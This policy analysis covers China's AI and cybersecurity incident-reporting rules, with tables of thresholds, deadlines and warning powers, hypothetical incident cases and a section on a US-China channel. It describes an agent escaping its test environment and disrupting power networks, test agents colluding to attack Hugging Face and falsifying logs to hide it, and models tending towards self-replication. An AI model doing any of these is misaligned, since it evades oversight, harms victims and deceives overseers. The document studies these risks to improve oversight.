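"Critical infrastructure" here means critical information infrastructure, the networks that support sectors such as finance, transport and energy. Anything below the "larger" thresholds is a "general" incident.

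The thresholds for cyber incidents are lower than those for industrial accidents. A loss of 30 million yuan makes a cyber incident "major" but an industrial accident only "larger". The cyber scale also uses minutes of disruption, which an operator can measure immediately, so an incident can be graded before the damage is estimated.

Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) adds that some data losses raise an incident's grade whatever their size. A leak or theft of "important data" makes an incident at least "larger", and a loss of "core data", a more sensitive class, makes it at least "major". If officials had classified a powerful model's weights as either, stealing them would be a reportable incident even if no service stopped and no customer lost money.

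None of the listed thresholds measures what an AI system can do. An agent that controls a power grid but has not yet switched anything off has caused no outage or losses. Officials could use the clause in each grade for other serious threats, but they would have to judge the case without a numerical threshold. County officials must do the same under the overall plan's clause on incidents that "may become major".

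### Who reports, to whom and how fast

Operators have to report incidents graded "larger" or above. The route depends on the operator.

| Operator | First report goes to | Latest time | If major or above, the recipient tells | Latest time after receipt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | Its sector's protection department and the police | 1 hour | The national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security | 30 minutes |
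| Central Party or state body, or a unit directly under it | The cyberspace office of its own department | 2 hours | The national CAC | 1 hour |
| Any other network operator | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | The national CAC, and other provincial departments | 1 hour |

By the slowest route, a report of a major incident therefore reaches the national CAC five hours after the operator's reporting period starts (4 + 1), compared with seven hours for an industrial accident. The fastest route takes an hour and a half. The CAC's explanation shows that the limits in the last column bind the offices that receive the reports, although a February 2026 report by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, presents them as deadlines for operators.

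An AI company would usually count as an "other" operator and have four hours to report an incident. The *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, as translated by CBL Translations, defines a network operator as the owner or manager of a network or a provider of network services, so the term covers a company that hosts a model on its own servers as well as one that sells access to it. A bank or power company that uses the model may have only one hour. Operators must require contractors that run or maintain their systems to tell them about incidents promptly, so a model supplier under such a contract would have to alert the bank or power company.

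A foreign developer with no network or service in China has no duty under these measures. Chinese officials would have to learn about a problem with its model from victims in China, from the news or from another government.

This route also bypasses the county and the city. An AI company reports to the provincial office, which informs other provincial departments, and the cyber measures do not require anyone to tell the county. Under Article 78 of the general law, a firm must also report to the county government if an accident disaster happens on its premises, so a careful company would send both reports. If a company followed only the cyber measures, the county might have to find out from the province.

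If the operator does not yet know the cause or likely course of the incident, it can start with a brief report giving its own details, the incident's time, place, type and grade, the harm so far and its response. The official form allows another 72 hours for the rest, although CBL's translation of the measures gives 24. A full analysis is due within 30 days after the operator has finished dealing with the incident. Four hours is a short time to understand a malfunctioning model, so staged reporting suits AI incidents fairly well.

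The operator still chooses the incident's grade, and therefore whether to report it. A company that estimates its losses at 4.9 million yuan has a "general" incident and no clear duty to report it under the measures. As a partial check, the measures encourage organisations and individuals to report incidents, and the CAC takes reports by telephone (12387), website, email and other channels. An employee who disagreed with her company's assessment could use these channels, but the measures do not guarantee her protection.

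According to Mayer Brown, the measures create no new substantive obligations and set no specific penalties. Those come from other laws, mainly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Operators face heavier punishment if late, false or concealed reports lead to serious harm. An operator that took reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. This gives an AI company that discovers its own mistake a reason to report it. The general law gives firms no incentive as explicit as this.

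### The Cybersecurity Law and its AI article

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to supporting research on AI theory and algorithms, building up training data and computing power, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. An official from the CAC's law bureau, quoted by 环球网, said the amendments clarified both the state's support for AI and the provisions on AI security.

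Article 20, in the law's chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity, does not require AI developers to do anything. AI Safety in China describes it as a policy signal that creates no binding obligations, and JETRO's report reaches the same conclusion.

The amended penalties matter more to AI companies. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to prepare emergency plans and report incidents. Before the amendment, a company that neglected these duties faced a fine only if it refused to correct the fault or had endangered cybersecurity. JETRO explains that under the new Article 61, a violation alone can bring a fine. If the consequences for cybersecurity are especially serious, the maximum fine is 10 million yuan for a company and 1 million yuan for a responsible individual.

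The amendment also broadened the law's reach abroad, which had been limited to harm to critical infrastructure. Article 77 now lets the authorities pursue foreign organisations and individuals who endanger China's cybersecurity, and freeze their assets if the consequences are serious. Officials can use this to punish a foreign developer whose model attacked Chinese networks, but it does not help them hear about the danger sooner.

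### Who issues a cyber warning

Under the Cybersecurity Law, the CAC coordinates the collection of cyber risk information and is responsible for publishing monitoring and warning information in a unified way. When the risk of an incident grows, the relevant departments of governments at provincial level and above must warn the public and publish protective measures, within their prescribed authority and procedures.

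The general law gives that duty to governments at the county level and above. Because the two laws differ, a county leader could again argue that the more specific one left the matter to the province, which recreates some of the uncertainty in Wuhan over who could warn the public.

The Party's central cyberspace office issued a national cybersecurity incident plan in June 2017, effective immediately, China Daily reported. The plan has six categories of incident and four levels of warning and response, according to Xinhua's *China introduces emergency cybersecurity plan* (2017). Reuters (2017) reported that it also requires departments to open international communication channels when an international threat suddenly appears. These channels would be useful if a dangerous AI system were spreading across borders.

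The cybersecurity plan of Cangxi, a county in Sichuan province, sets out how the national, provincial and city plans divide the warning colours and who activates each level of the county's own response.

| Grade of incident, actual or expected | Warning | Who issues it | Who activates the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major | Red | National cybersecurity emergency office | Provincial emergency office (level I) |
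| Major | Orange | Provincial emergency office | City emergency office (level II) |
| Larger | Yellow | City emergency office | County cyber office, once the county's Party cyber committee approves (level III) |
| General | Blue | County emergency office, or the city's if several counties, departments or industries are involved | The same as for "larger" (level III) |

Cangxi has three response levels, while the national scheme has four. The central government issues a red warning, but the provincial government declares a level I response.

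On its own, Cangxi can issue only a blue warning, which does not give it the power to close dangerous places or move people. If an AI agent were attacking the controls of the local waterworks, the county could immediately advise residents to store water. To get the stronger powers through the cyber plan, it would have to persuade the provincial office to issue an orange warning.

A county might be able to avoid that wait by issuing a higher alert under the general law. Only certain documents can limit the power to warn in Article 64, and the national cyber plan is not one of them because a Party office issued it. But few county leaders would test that argument during an emergency, especially against the Party office that coordinates the response.

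Under the Cangxi plan, the county's propaganda department publishes the news during a level I or II response, with guidance from the city, and no other department may do so without approval. A separate plan covers incidents involving illegal or harmful content. The same county office could therefore handle a fake video made with AI and a network attack by an AI agent under different plans.

### A technical guide for AI emergencies

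One official text deals specifically with AI emergencies. It is a guide to responding to emergencies in generative AI services, issued by the secretariat of TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 consulted on a draft for two weeks in December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. China Law & Practice's *Practical Guidelines for Cybersecurity Standards* (2025) dates the final guide to 15 September 2025, a week before its public release.

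Summaries disagree about how many types of incident the guide contains. AI Safety in China describes three:

- Content incidents, in which a service produces illegal or harmful information, including hacking techniques.
- Data incidents, such as leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data.
- Cyberattacks, such as tampering with a model or overloading a service until it stops.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten categories, but the two counts probably describe the same scheme. Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) reports that the guide lists these three types "among others" and takes its classification from a national standard, GB/T 20986-2023. The CAC's reporting form, which JETRO reproduces, lists nine types of incident, and operators use the same standard to choose among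 them. The form omits content incidents, which would make ten. The guide therefore seems to adopt all ten categories and focus on the three most relevant to generative AI.

The guide grades incidents from 1 (most serious) to 4, based on the importance of the services or data affected, the business loss and the social harm. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of grade 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of grade 2.

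The guide divides the response into preparation, monitoring and early warning, handling, and review. A company should set up a response team, run drills and monitor its models' inputs and outputs. When something goes wrong, staff classify the incident, activate a plan and contain the damage, for instance by suspending the service or retraining the model. They also notify regulators if the incident is significant.

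That last step is not itself a legal duty. The guide belongs to a series of technical documents that promote standards and offer practical guidance, according to the preface to a January 2026 draft in the series. A company that ignored the guide would break the law only if it also broke a binding rule, such as the CAC's four-hour deadline. But a regulator may well ask after an incident whether the company followed official guidance, so the guide can still influence behaviour.

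The guide and the binding measures do not cover the same events. Under the guide, it is a content incident if a chatbot gives millions of users false and dangerous advice because of a fault in its training. The measures' thresholds for harmful content, as JETRO lists them, apply when somebody has attacked or altered a website or platform. The chatbot's company could therefore have an AI emergency by TC260's standard but no clear obligation to report it to the CAC.

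According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the guide does not mention loss of control or any dangerous misuse of AI other than cyberattacks. Chinese researchers are aware of the risk of losing control. The newsletter also summarises a Shanghai AI Lab study in which more than half of 21 language models showed a tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication" in test scenarios. A company whose model did this outside a test would have to classify the event under one of the existing types, and the closest on the CAC's form might be "abnormal incident" or "latent security risk".

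The guide's focus on services leaves out a dangerous failure inside a laboratory, before the company has offered the model to anyone. Lawyers and industry experts writing in Science, including Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, point out that Chinese AI regulation concentrates on companies that provide services and exempts scientific research and the open release of models. They suggest a more cautious approach to the most advanced systems. Until China adopts one, a laboratory failure is more likely to fall under the general cyber measures than under a rule about AI.

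### The industry ministry's data plan

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a separate emergency plan for data in industry, telecommunications and radio. The plan took effect on 1 November 2024 and covers incidents in which data is altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used. It would apply if an AI system stole or corrupted data in one of those fields.

| Level | Who issues the warning | Who activates the response |
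|---|---|---|
| Red, level I | The ministry's data security office, after the ministry's cyber leading group agrees | The same office, on a decision of the national data security coordination mechanism or with the leading group's approval |
| Orange, level II | The same as for red | The ministry's data security office |
| Yellow, level III | The local industry or telecoms regulator | The local regulator |
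| Blue, level IV | The local industry or telecoms regulator | The company itself |

The ministry's deadlines are shorter than the CAC's. A company that judges an incident to be "larger" or above must tell the local regulator immediately. If the regulator thinks the incident is major, it must telephone the ministry within ten minutes of discovery and send a written report within 30. The ministry's data security office must then telephone the leading group within 20 minutes of discovery and write to it within 40. These limits would bring news to the ministry's leaders very quickly, but only after the company had reported the incident, and the rules set no deadline for that beyond "immediately".

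The same event can receive opposite grades under the two systems. Suppose an AI agent corrupts data in a telecoms network that counts as critical infrastructure, and the whole network goes down for seven hours. Under the CAC's thresholds, the incident is "especially major" because the outage lasted more than six hours. Under the ministry's plan, an interruption of less than eight hours is "general", the lowest grade, unless the incident meets some other test.

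The CAC and the ministry also grade financial losses differently. The ministry's top grade begins at 1 billion yuan, ten times the CAC's figure. A loss of 30 million yuan is "major" under the CAC's rules but "general" under the ministry's. A company could therefore have to send an urgent report to the CAC but not to the ministry. For leaks of ordinary personal information, both use thresholds of 1 million, 10 million and 100 million people.

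### Several authorities for one incident

An AI company with a serious incident may have to inform several authorities at once. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) sets out some of the duties that overlap with the CAC's measures.

| Authority | When the company must report to it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Provincial cyberspace office | Cybersecurity incident graded "larger" or above | 4 hours |
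| Local industry or telecoms regulator | Data incident in the ministry's field, graded "larger" or above | Immediately |
| Police | Suspected crime, such as illegal entry into a computer system | 24 hours |
| Financial regulator | Incident in a tightly regulated business such as finance | As little as 1 hour |
| Industry ministry's vulnerability platform | Security flaw in a network product | 2 days |
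| County government | Accident disaster on the company's premises | Immediately |

If hackers used an AI agent to steal the records of 12 million users from a telecoms company, at least the first three duties would probably apply, and the incident would be "major" for both the CAC and the industry ministry. Because the duties overlap, a provincial office that withheld the report could not stop the news from reaching Beijing through the ministry or the police. But the overlap also means that engineers may spend the first hours filling in forms when they should be containing the attack.

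The rules on coordination are less clear than those on reporting. Despite the CAC's role under the overall plan, the industry ministry's plan places data emergencies under the national data security coordination mechanism. It requires the ministry's regulators to cooperate with other departments but does not name a lead department. The ministry also has an older plan for incidents on public networks. According to CMS's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*, the emergency office under that plan answers to both the ministry and the CAC.

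The police have their own role in protecting critical infrastructure. According to DigiChina, a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, the protection system was designed for the CAC to oversee so that no single ministry would dominate it. In Cangxi county, the police bureau handles monitoring, warnings and emergency response for critical infrastructure, while the Party's cyber office coordinates the whole response. An attack on a power station would involve the police and the cyber office from the first hour, along with the provincial leaders who by default command the response to any major incident.

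None of these rules settles whose grade prevails when the authorities disagree. Companies are safest using the highest grade that any of the authorities would give, and officials are safest treating the CAC as coordinator until someone above it decides otherwise. The question is harder when an AI incident harms no network, because the CAC's claim to coordinate is then weak too.

### Risk notices about AI

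Agencies can also tell the public about a dangerous AI product without issuing a statutory warning. Section 5.2 of the industry ministry's data plan requires regulators to publish cautionary information that concerns the public. The ministry's 2017 measures on internet threats cover malicious programs, security weaknesses and other threats that have harmed or may harm the public. A flaw that let outsiders take over a popular AI agent would fit that description.

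A technical body such as the national internet emergency centre, which helps run the CAC's reporting channels, could explain the flaw and advise users to install an update or disconnect the agent. That advice might be enough for most users, but like other risk notices, it would not give a county the power to close a building or suspend a service.

The ministry's formal data warnings, by contrast, may not reach the public. Each must state its "scope of release" (发布范围), so a regulator can send a yellow warning only to the companies concerned. This is sensible when publicity would help attackers exploit a flaw before companies had repaired it, but much less so when ordinary users are running the faulty system at home and could protect themselves by switching it off.

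### Plans under revision

These arrangements may soon change. In March 2026, Shanghai's emergency management bureau told city departments that a new national round of writing and revising emergency plans was fully under way. It asked them to assess every special plan more than two years old, finish any necessary revisions in principle by the end of the year, and adjust their work as national plans changed. The national cyber plan dates from 2017, before anyone could buy access to a generative AI model capable of writing an attack program.

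## A frontier AI incident followed from developer to national leaders

There is no public record of a frontier AI incident passing from a Chinese developer to national leaders under these rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the closest precedent, the official reaction in early 2026 to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. But anybody could download and examine OpenClaw, unlike a dangerous system inside a laboratory. For such a system, the rules can only be tested on hypothetical cases.

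### An agent escapes from a test in Hangzhou

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, is testing an AI agent that can operate computers by itself. At midnight the agent escapes its test environment and begins to disrupt networks in Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Anhui. A power company's control network in Anhui stops entirely. The company's staff discover this at 01:00, and at 03:00 the developer's engineers realise that their agent is the cause.

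The power company has less time to report than most operators because it runs critical information infrastructure, a category that includes energy under the State Council's 2021 regulation. The developer is probably an ordinary operator, but the regulation also covers other important systems whose failure could seriously endanger national security or public welfare, so the shorter deadline might apply to a large AI company too.

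| Time | Event or latest time for a report |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | The agent begins to disrupt networks |
| 01:00 | The power company discovers the outage |
| 02:00 | The power company must have told its sector's protection department and the police |
| 02:30 | The national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security must have heard from them |
| 03:00 | The developer traces the disruption to its agent |
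| Just after 06:00 | The outage becomes "especially major" if the network is still down |
| 07:00 | The developer must have told Zhejiang's cyberspace office |
| 08:00 | That office must have told the national CAC |

The longest lawful delay after discovery is therefore an hour and a half for critical infrastructure (1 + ½) and five hours for an ordinary operator (4 + 1). Measured from midnight, the delays are two and a half hours and eight hours, respectively. CBL Translations' English text of the CAC's measures requires operators to assess an incident once they become aware of it, so the time before discovery does not count toward these limits.

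In this case, Beijing would know about the power failure five and a half hours before anyone had to tell it that an AI agent was the cause. During that gap, the outage would reach the top grade, "especially major", and national leaders could be deciding how to respond while believing that a foreign government had attacked the power grid.

Officials might learn the cause even later, because an operator that cannot yet assess it may leave it for a later report. A developer that knows its agent did the damage cannot honestly use this extension, but one that only suspects this probably can.

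The developer also has two arguments for not reporting at all. First, the damage is on other companies' networks, and the measures do not clearly require a company to report damage that its software caused elsewhere. Its lawyers could say that the victims should report it. Second, the grade depends on how much harm the developer counts. Suppose there were no power failure and one company in each of the three provinces lost 8 million yuan. Each company would have a "larger" incident, which its provincial office need not pass to the national CAC. The developer may be the only one who knows that the three incidents have the same cause. Their combined loss of 24 million yuan would be "major", but the translated measures contain no rule for adding up different operators' losses.

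The general law's duty to report any emergency partly fills this gap. The developer's district government would then have to inform Hangzhou, and Hangzhou would have to inform the province. None of these steps has a general deadline in hours.

The published deadlines cover reports up to the national CAC, but neither the measures nor the published text of the overall plan sets a time limit for telling the Party centre or the State Council. Because the CAC is both a Party and a state office, a report should need few further steps to reach them, but outsiders cannot check how long this takes. If the incident involves state secrets, the operator must follow separate reporting rules.

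### Command and warnings in three provinces

The developer has to act first, by shutting down the agent and preserving records of what it did. Its district government must also respond at once. District officials can go to the building and make sure the company has cut the agent's access, but they cannot repair a network in Anhui.

By default, each province commands the response to a major incident in its territory. Because this incident crosses provincial boundaries, responsibility can pass to the State Council, but the centre sets up a national command body only "when necessary". Until it does, three provincial headquarters may be running the response with different powers. Anhui can restore its power supply but cannot order a company in Hangzhou to switch off a server. Zhejiang can give that order, but its networks may be the least affected.

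The CAC coordinates the three provinces but does not command them. The State Council's regulation makes the Ministry of Public Security responsible for guiding and supervising the protection of the power company, under the CAC's overall coordination. Anhui's officials could therefore receive advice from two central bodies while taking orders from their own governor and Party secretary.

The Cybersecurity Law and plans such as Cangxi's assign public warnings to provincial departments or the national cyber office. Anhui could tell other operators in the province to disconnect vulnerable systems without waiting for the national office to issue a red warning. A county that relied on the cyber rules alone might wait for the province.

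The developer can act faster than any of them. The Emergency Response Law does not forbid it from phoning the affected companies to tell them which connections to cut. At 03:00 its engineers know more about the agent than anyone in government, and they would waste that advantage if all they did was file a report at 07:00.

### A dangerous test result before any harm

Now suppose the agent never escapes, but the developer's tests show that it could break into a power company's network without help. The four-hour deadline does not apply, because the CAC's definition of an incident requires actual harm. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, writes in *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* that the measures appear more limited in scope than some other recent rules.

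A cautious engineer could still report the result as an "abnormal sign" under the Emergency Response Law, but a manager could reply that the agent is safe as long as it stays in the laboratory.

China's rules on generative AI would not necessarily reveal the result either. Zhang and colleagues explain that providers of certain public services must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The developer in Hangzhou has not applied to release anything. Even if it had, the assessment might have missed the result, because the recommended standard covers 31 risks, mainly concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A February 2024 draft had directed providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons.

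In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies pledged to do more than the rules require by assessing safety before releasing a model and continuing to test it afterwards. But promising to test does not commit them to telling the government what they find. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations, according to Zhang and colleagues. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

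Officials have already seen dangerous test results without treating them as emergencies. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published its tests of 15 open-source coding models. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk. In one set of tests, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. No statutory warning period began after the results were published.

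If the developer did tell its district government, officials who concluded that a major incident might occur would have to report it immediately, whatever its current grade. But until someone reports the result, the incident has no grade or commander, and no one has a duty to warn the public.

The power to stop the work is also unclear. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a "safety valve" that would let the State Council, under strict conditions to prevent abuse, temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI. His proposal suggests that existing law does not clearly provide this power. Emergency powers to close premises or stop production were written for visible hazards, and officials would have to interpret them broadly to cover a model whose dangerous behavior had appeared only in a test.

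Central bodies can act on a product's risks before a disaster when they can examine the product themselves, as they could with OpenClaw. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned through its vulnerability database that configuration faults, misleading instructions or a malicious takeover could lead the agent to act without authorisation. In March the national internet emergency centre warned that it might misunderstand its users and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators also moved to restrict its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The software was already in wide use when they took these steps.

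### An outbreak with suspected AI assistance

Suppose instead that doctors in Chengdu, in western China, find a cluster of unexplained illness, and the Hangzhou developer finds conversations suggesting that one of its users sought help with a dangerous pathogen. No computer network is harmed, so the CAC's four-hour deadline does not apply. The National Health Commission coordinates the response.

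The doctors' duties do not depend on whether AI was involved. Under the disease laws, their report should reach Beijing about four hours after they recognise the cluster, and the local government can then warn residents.

The developer's evidence follows a different route. The company should report it to its local government or a relevant department, but the general law sets no deadline in hours. If the company tells the police in Hangzhou, they may be able to find the user, but they may not know about the patients in Chengdu. The lowest authority over both cities is in Beijing. A health official there could have the illness report for days before learning that a user of an AI system might have helped cause the illness.

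Suspected AI assistance may be less urgent than a suspected deliberate attack. An attack would bring in the Ministry of Public Security and could also make the event a social safety incident, a category that carries no duty to warn. Police might also want to keep the investigation secret. That secrecy should not delay health advice, because residents need to know the symptoms and how to avoid infection whether or not anyone released the disease on purpose.

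| | Network disruption | Dangerous test result | Outbreak with suspected AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's deadline | Four hours, if it must report | No deadline in hours | No deadline in hours |
| When national authorities must hear | Five hours after discovery, or an hour and a half for critical infrastructure | No fixed time | About four hours after doctors recognise the cluster |
| Who coordinates | CAC | Unclear | National Health Commission |
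| Who commands | Each affected province, unless the centre takes over | Nobody | The local or provincial government, depending on the grade |
| Who warns the public | Provincial departments or the national cyber office | Nobody has to, though agencies may issue a risk notice | Governments from county level up |

The health system would probably detect the outbreak before the cyber system detected its cause, because AI companies that find an alarming conversation have no reporting duty comparable to a doctor's.

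### The attack on Hugging Face

A real attack in July 2026 took much longer to trace than the one in the Hangzhou case. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

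| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

According to the dates in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company recognised its agents' role in the attack nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim made it public.

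If a Chinese company had taken as long to recognise its own agents, the CAC's deadline would have made little difference. The national CAC would have had to hear from the company within five hours of the discovery, but the discovery itself would have taken about 216 hours. Reporting would account for about 2 per cent of the total (5 ÷ 221). Cutting the four-hour deadline to one hour would save three hours out of more than nine days.

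A Chinese victim would have had its own duty to report the incident if it was serious enough. Its report could have alerted Beijing much earlier, as Hugging Face's disclosure did the public. But the victim might not have known who was responsible, and until OpenAI identified its agents, nobody could be sure that stopping them would end the danger.

The agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Chinese law punishes officials who falsify reports, but those penalties cannot deter an AI agent, and an engineer who relies on a false log might send a false report in good faith. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring developers to keep records on a separate system that the agent under test cannot change.

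This is only one case, and it happened outside China. A less capable agent might be easier to trace, and a company with better monitoring might have found it within minutes. Still, the attack suggests that rules for AI incidents should emphasize discovery at least as much as reporting deadlines.

### Capability thresholds as early warnings

To allow action before an AI system causes harm, Zhang and colleagues propose requiring each developer of frontier AI to adopt a "frontier safety policy". In it, the developer would name the dangerous capabilities it will test for, set a threshold for each and commit to particular safeguards if a model reaches that threshold. For example, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon might need stronger security and tighter limits on who could use it.

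The proposal draws on the four phases of emergency management in Chinese law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Writing the thresholds and safeguards in advance would belong to prevention, and testing models against them would be part of monitoring and warning. The paper compares this testing to seismic monitoring, which looks for signs of an earthquake before officials can count the damage.

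China could introduce such policies through its existing register of generative AI services. To register a model, a developer would have to show its policy and pass tests for catastrophic risks, in addition to the content checks already required. The policy would have to set several thresholds above the model's current abilities, so that the company would have a plan before a model reached them.

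With a threshold for autonomous hacking, the engineers in the Hangzhou case could report that a test had crossed it, without having to decide whether the result was an "abnormal sign" of an emergency. But registration happens before a service is released to the public, and this agent is still in internal testing. The proposal would help only if the duties to test and report also applied during development. Zhang and colleagues recommend dedicated channels between developers and the authorities, which could carry such reports.

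Thresholds have been voluntary for most companies, and companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Eight had not done so by December 2025, including all three Chinese signatories that Zhang and colleagues list. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that published the first such policy, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The paper treats this as a reason to make the policies compulsory. A legal duty would make it harder for a company to abandon its policy when a competitor moved ahead, though regulators would still have to enforce it.

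Evaluations can also be a poor guide to what later models will do. In 2025, researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and other institutions tested seven frontier models with PACEbench, a set of simulated cyberattacks. None could get past realistic defences, and the researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. That may have been right about those seven models, but less than a year later newer agents broke into Hugging Face.

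Even a fairly good test would produce many false alarms if dangerous models were rare. Suppose 20 models in 1,000 are dangerous, and a test identifies 80 per cent of them but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It would flag 16 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. It would also miss four dangerous models. Public warnings after every alarm would soon lose their effect, but a confidential report to a technical agency, followed by a second test, would do much less harm if the alarm were false.

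Perhaps the hardest problem is that developers judge themselves. A company can set its own threshold too high or stop testing before it finds a problem. A county government has a similar conflict of interest when it must report an accident that may show it failed to inspect a factory. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that self-governance can lead to opacity or underreporting, and that government control can make requirements too rigid.

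Independent testing would help, and China already has bodies that could do some of it. CAICT tested the 15 coding models, and Shanghai AI Lab has a suite of tests for frontier risks. The lab and Concordia AI have published a framework with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risks. If a model reached a yellow line, regulators could require the developer to report it confidentially and have the model tested by an outside body before going further.

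The law could also make it safer for companies to report incidents. Zhang and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat reporting a serious incident as an admission of wrongdoing. China's disease laws already protect people whose reports turn out to be false alarms. A similar rule for AI would give companies less reason to wait for certainty before reporting.

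Foreign rules allow more time for reporting than China's measures for network incidents, but they cover some dangers that China's measures leave out. The European code allows two days for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California requires a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so a developer there may have to report before anyone is hurt. A Chinese rule that combined the CAC's short deadline with California's broader trigger would cover more of the Hangzhou case than either rule does alone.

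Thresholds would still miss dangers that nobody had thought to test for, so a company that passed every test could still cause an emergency. Zhang and colleagues accept that the policies work best for risks that developers can anticipate and measure. Even so, the policies are a useful addition to incident reporting.

### Should the centre or local governments warn?

Central agencies are better suited than local governments to assess a dangerous AI system. They have more specialists than a county does, and a model on the internet can reach every province at once. Conflicting advice from 31 provinces would confuse companies that operate nationwide. Local governments were among OpenClaw's users, so many of them would have been badly placed to judge its risks.

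However, if a national judgement is wrong, local officials who rely on it will all repeat the mistake. In its 2025 report, CAICT ranked loss of control over AI as a "medium-low" priority because it thought the danger severe but unlikely in the near term. That may have been a sensible use of limited resources, but if the ranking was too low, officials who relied on it would have underestimated the risk. Central leaders also want China's AI industry to succeed, which may make them reluctant to announce that one of its leading products is dangerous.

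Local governments can see the damage in their area, but its cause may lie elsewhere. If a power failure stops the water pumps in an Anhui county, officials there can tell residents to store water without understanding the Hangzhou agent. A warning at 01:00 would come seven hours before the deadline for Zhejiang's office to tell the national CAC about the agent.

It therefore makes sense for central agencies to warn about the AI system and for local governments to warn about its effects. The national internet emergency centre could tell operators which software to disconnect, while counties could tell residents about failures of water, power or hospital services. Counties should not need approval to give advice about a danger they can observe themselves.

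This division helps least before any harm occurs, because a county then has nothing to observe and must rely on the developer or central experts. Even broad local powers to warn would not have exposed the dangerous test result in Hangzhou. For that kind of danger, requiring the developer to report matters more than whether central or local government holds the authority.

Some Chinese experts also want countries to share warnings with each other. In November 2025 an expert group of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed shared tools for testing models and international procedures for suspending risky experiments. AI Safety in China observes that official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety, so the proposal may have had little support from political leaders.

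### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. They also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term.

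The announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents the channel would cover or what information each side would share, as the Greek technology outlet InfoCom reported in September 2026. No published rule sets a deadline for the Chinese government to notify the US government, although a company in Hangzhou must report a serious network incident to its provincial office within a set time.

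On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China had agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to discuss how to test advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Those talks could address dangerous capabilities before they caused an incident. By late November the two governments had repeated their commitment to the direct line but had not announced that it was working.

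Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). The military agreement would not by itself help with the Hangzhou case, in which a civilian company accidentally loses control of an agent.

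It is also unclear who would speak for China. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry said it would continue follow-up work under that arrangement (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Trade negotiators may therefore run the talks. But in an emergency, the CAC would have the reports from AI companies, the police might have the evidence, and the Party centre would probably want to approve any message about a grave incident.

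A trade official without technical staff could do little more than pass messages between these bodies. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at a consultancy, told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff. He also said both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for notifying each other. China's cyber measures partly meet the need for domestic reporting rules, but leave out dangerous test results and many harms that do not involve networks.

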